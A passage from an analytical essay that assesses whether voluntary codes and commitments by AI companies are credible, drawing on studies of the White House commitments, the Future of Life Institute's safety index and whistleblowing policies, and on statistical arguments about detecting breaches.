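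*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) describes two further problems. One company's failure often damages the whole industry, so each company has a reason to let the others pay for restoring trust. And a company that already has the badge can rely on it and make less effort, which may be why Responsible Care members improved so slowly. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes arose in industries that the public distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. The existence of a code is therefore not a sign of good conduct, since an industry that writes one may well have a problem.

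The same thing can happen with individuals. If a professional body let anyone advertise that they followed its code on AI risk, the people most eager to do so would include consultants with a product to sell. A respected researcher would gain little from the label and might not want to be associated with them.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

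In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

Some of the indicators relate directly to what companies tell the public about risk. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. None earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology. OpenAI ranked first but did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations.

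There are good objections to the scores. A zero means only that the scorers found too little published evidence, so a company that quietly kept a promise scores the same as one that broke it. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, several of them only because they made no audio or images to watermark. Wang and colleagues also found many of the commitments vague. Two people scoring independently agreed on 76 per cent of the items before discussion. If each had said yes to about half the items at random, they would have agreed on about 50 per cent, so 76 per cent is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement.

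A single judgement about one company can also change a result. The paper gives the average for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the text and 100 per cent in the accompanying table.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41. This looks like the opposite of adverse selection, since the better scorers joined, but the Forum's members are large developers that publish a great deal anyway. They also do less well on some other measures. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100 and five Forum members finished in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The average fell from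 58 to 40 in a year, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the index's criteria and the addition of new companies.

Wang and colleagues' study shows which companies could prove that they had kept their commitments. Its larger gap is that nobody scored the companies in early 2023, before the commitments, so the results cannot show whether the commitments changed anything.

### The AI Safety Index

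The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, on a scale where A is worth 4.0. The institute separately rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points.

| Company | Overall grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 5.7 |
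| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 0.5 |

All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing system works, such as by tracking appeals, retaliation and whether people who reported were satisfied. They also scored zero for outside certification and for watching for retaliation in the year after a case closes. So even the companies with good written rules could not show an outsider that the rules work.

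The index treats a company's record separately from its policy, and the two often don't match. The reviewers thought this was true of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta is the most striking case, because Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote a critical memoir about Facebook, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches an order not to disparage the company.

Events since July have cast doubt on one of the scores. Based on Google's own survey answers, the institute gave the company 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, and 9 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. But by Andreas Kirsch's account, the lifetime ban that came to light in October had no exemption for protected disclosures. The institute was not careless, since it had warned that it cannot verify what companies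 tell it, but staff who relied on the 9 would have been badly misled.

Some of OpenAI's scores also look wrong compared with its policy. It scored zero for anonymous two-way reporting, even though its Integrity Line lets the Compliance team reply to people without learning who they are. It scored 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days, even though its two-day target covers misconduct but not safety concerns.

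The institute is a campaigning organisation, which affects how companies earn credit in the index. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Another gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that sincerely disagrees with that statement loses credit for its opinion, which a code on public statements ought to avoid. At least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is also a campaigner. She runs Encode, one of the two groups that supported the July petition.

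The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre or disagreed sharply. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. But the institute publishes the evidence behind the grades, and readers can use it without accepting the grades.

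The Future of Life Institute's index may also have some influence. In the survey for the previous edition, published in December 2025, OpenAI said that its whistleblowing policy set no timelines. Its new policy, dated 12 January 2026, set some. But OpenAI was already working on the revision and other groups had been pressing the company, so the index was at most part of the reason for the change.

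A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A count of breaches would miss these changes, so anyone judging a code should keep a copy of each version and compare them.

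### Signs that a code is credible

Outsiders can seldom measure a code's effect directly, but they can look for features that a code written for show would probably lack. The table applies five such checks to OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, the ACM code and the false-statement rule in California's SB 53.

| Sign | OpenAI's policy | ACM's code | SB 53's false-statement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
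| Published text | Yes, but staff contracts are private | Yes | Yes |
| Outside deciders | No. The company's own staff, executives and board decide | Partly. Volunteers decide, but all belong to ACM's own bodies | Yes, a court |
| Published outcomes | None | For misconduct in papers, but not for public statements | Court records would be public, but no case seems to exist yet |
| Penalties that cost something | Yes, up to dismissal | For academics who need ACM's venues, but hardly for engineers | Up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a large developer |
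| Cases decided against the body's own interest | None known | None known over a statement about risk | None yet |

A published text is the weakest evidence that a code works because it is the easiest to produce, though its absence is a bad sign. Published outcomes are much stronger evidence, provided they include complaints that the body rejected. Otherwise, a company could publish three cases that make it look good and leave out forty others. AIWI's ratings of AI companies already reserve their top level for those that publish such evidence.

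Penalties need more care than the other signs, because a heavy penalty makes a code credible only when someone independent decides who gets it. OpenAI scores best on penalties and worst on who decides and on outcomes. Its staff know the company can fire them but cannot see how it decides, which can frighten them without making their statements more honest.

A decision against the enforcing body's own interest is the hardest sign to fake that a code works. If an AI company publicly corrected its chief executive's reassurance and cut the chief executive's bonus, few people would think the code was for show. Dismissing a junior press officer would prove much less. A body may have made no such decision because no occasion has come up, so an observer should look for times when it could have acted and did not. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its experimental tests. If a court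 agrees, outsiders can check whether the company acted against whoever approved the statements.

California sued OpenAI despite the state's interest in tax revenue, but the suit relied on older laws, so it is weak evidence of how the Attorney General will use SB 53.

### Why an absence of cases proves little

A body that learns of few breaches can have a clean record even when members break its code, yet companies and professional bodies sometimes offer such a record as evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a body has 1,000 members, 2 per cent of them break the code each year, and the body learns of 5 per cent of breaches. On average, there would be 20 breaches a year and the body would learn of one. Each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being found in breach, so the probability that the body finds no breaches in a year is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent.

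A year in which no breaches come to light is still some evidence that members are following the code. If an observer began by thinking it equally likely that nobody breaks the code and that 2 per cent of members do, one such year would raise the probability that nobody does from 50 to 73 per cent, and three in a row would raise it to 95. This assumes that the body continues to learn of 5 per cent of breaches. If members became afraid to report each other and that figure fell to 1 per cent, three such years would raise the probability only to 65 per cent, but an observer who didn't know about the fear would still put it at 95.

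The detection rate may be even lower in practice. ACM receives at most about one complaint a year under its code for every 10,000 members. If 2 per cent of members broke the code each year, no more than one breach in 200 would lead to a complaint. But complaints could also be rare because few members break the code.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute disagreed about how to assess this. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the clean record. The first group had the better argument, since none of the three companies has published a whistleblowing policy, and reporters are less likely to hear about a dispute at a company that few insiders talk about.

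More complaints can be a good sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports from American public companies that used the same hotline provider. Companies whose staff made more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The study can't prove that the reports caused the difference, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and face fewer lawsuits and fines. But it is a strong reason not to treat a rise in complaints after a new code as a sign that the code has failed.

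A company can learn more from random checks than from waiting for complaints. Suppose an outside panel checks 80 randomly chosen statements about risk each year, and 2 per cent of all such statements break the code. The chance that the panel's sample contains no breaches is about 20 per cent in any one year and about 4 per cent two years running. This result holds even if people are afraid to report breaches, but the panel has to be good enough to spot them.

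An anonymous survey can show whether staff are afraid to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70 per cent should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". A company should ask both before and after it introduces the code, so that it has the baseline that the study of the White House commitments lacked. If 200 people answer each time, a rise from 60 to 70 per cent is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. An outsider should run the survey, since the most frightened staff will not trust their employer to keep it anonymous. The outsider should also report how many people declined to answer.
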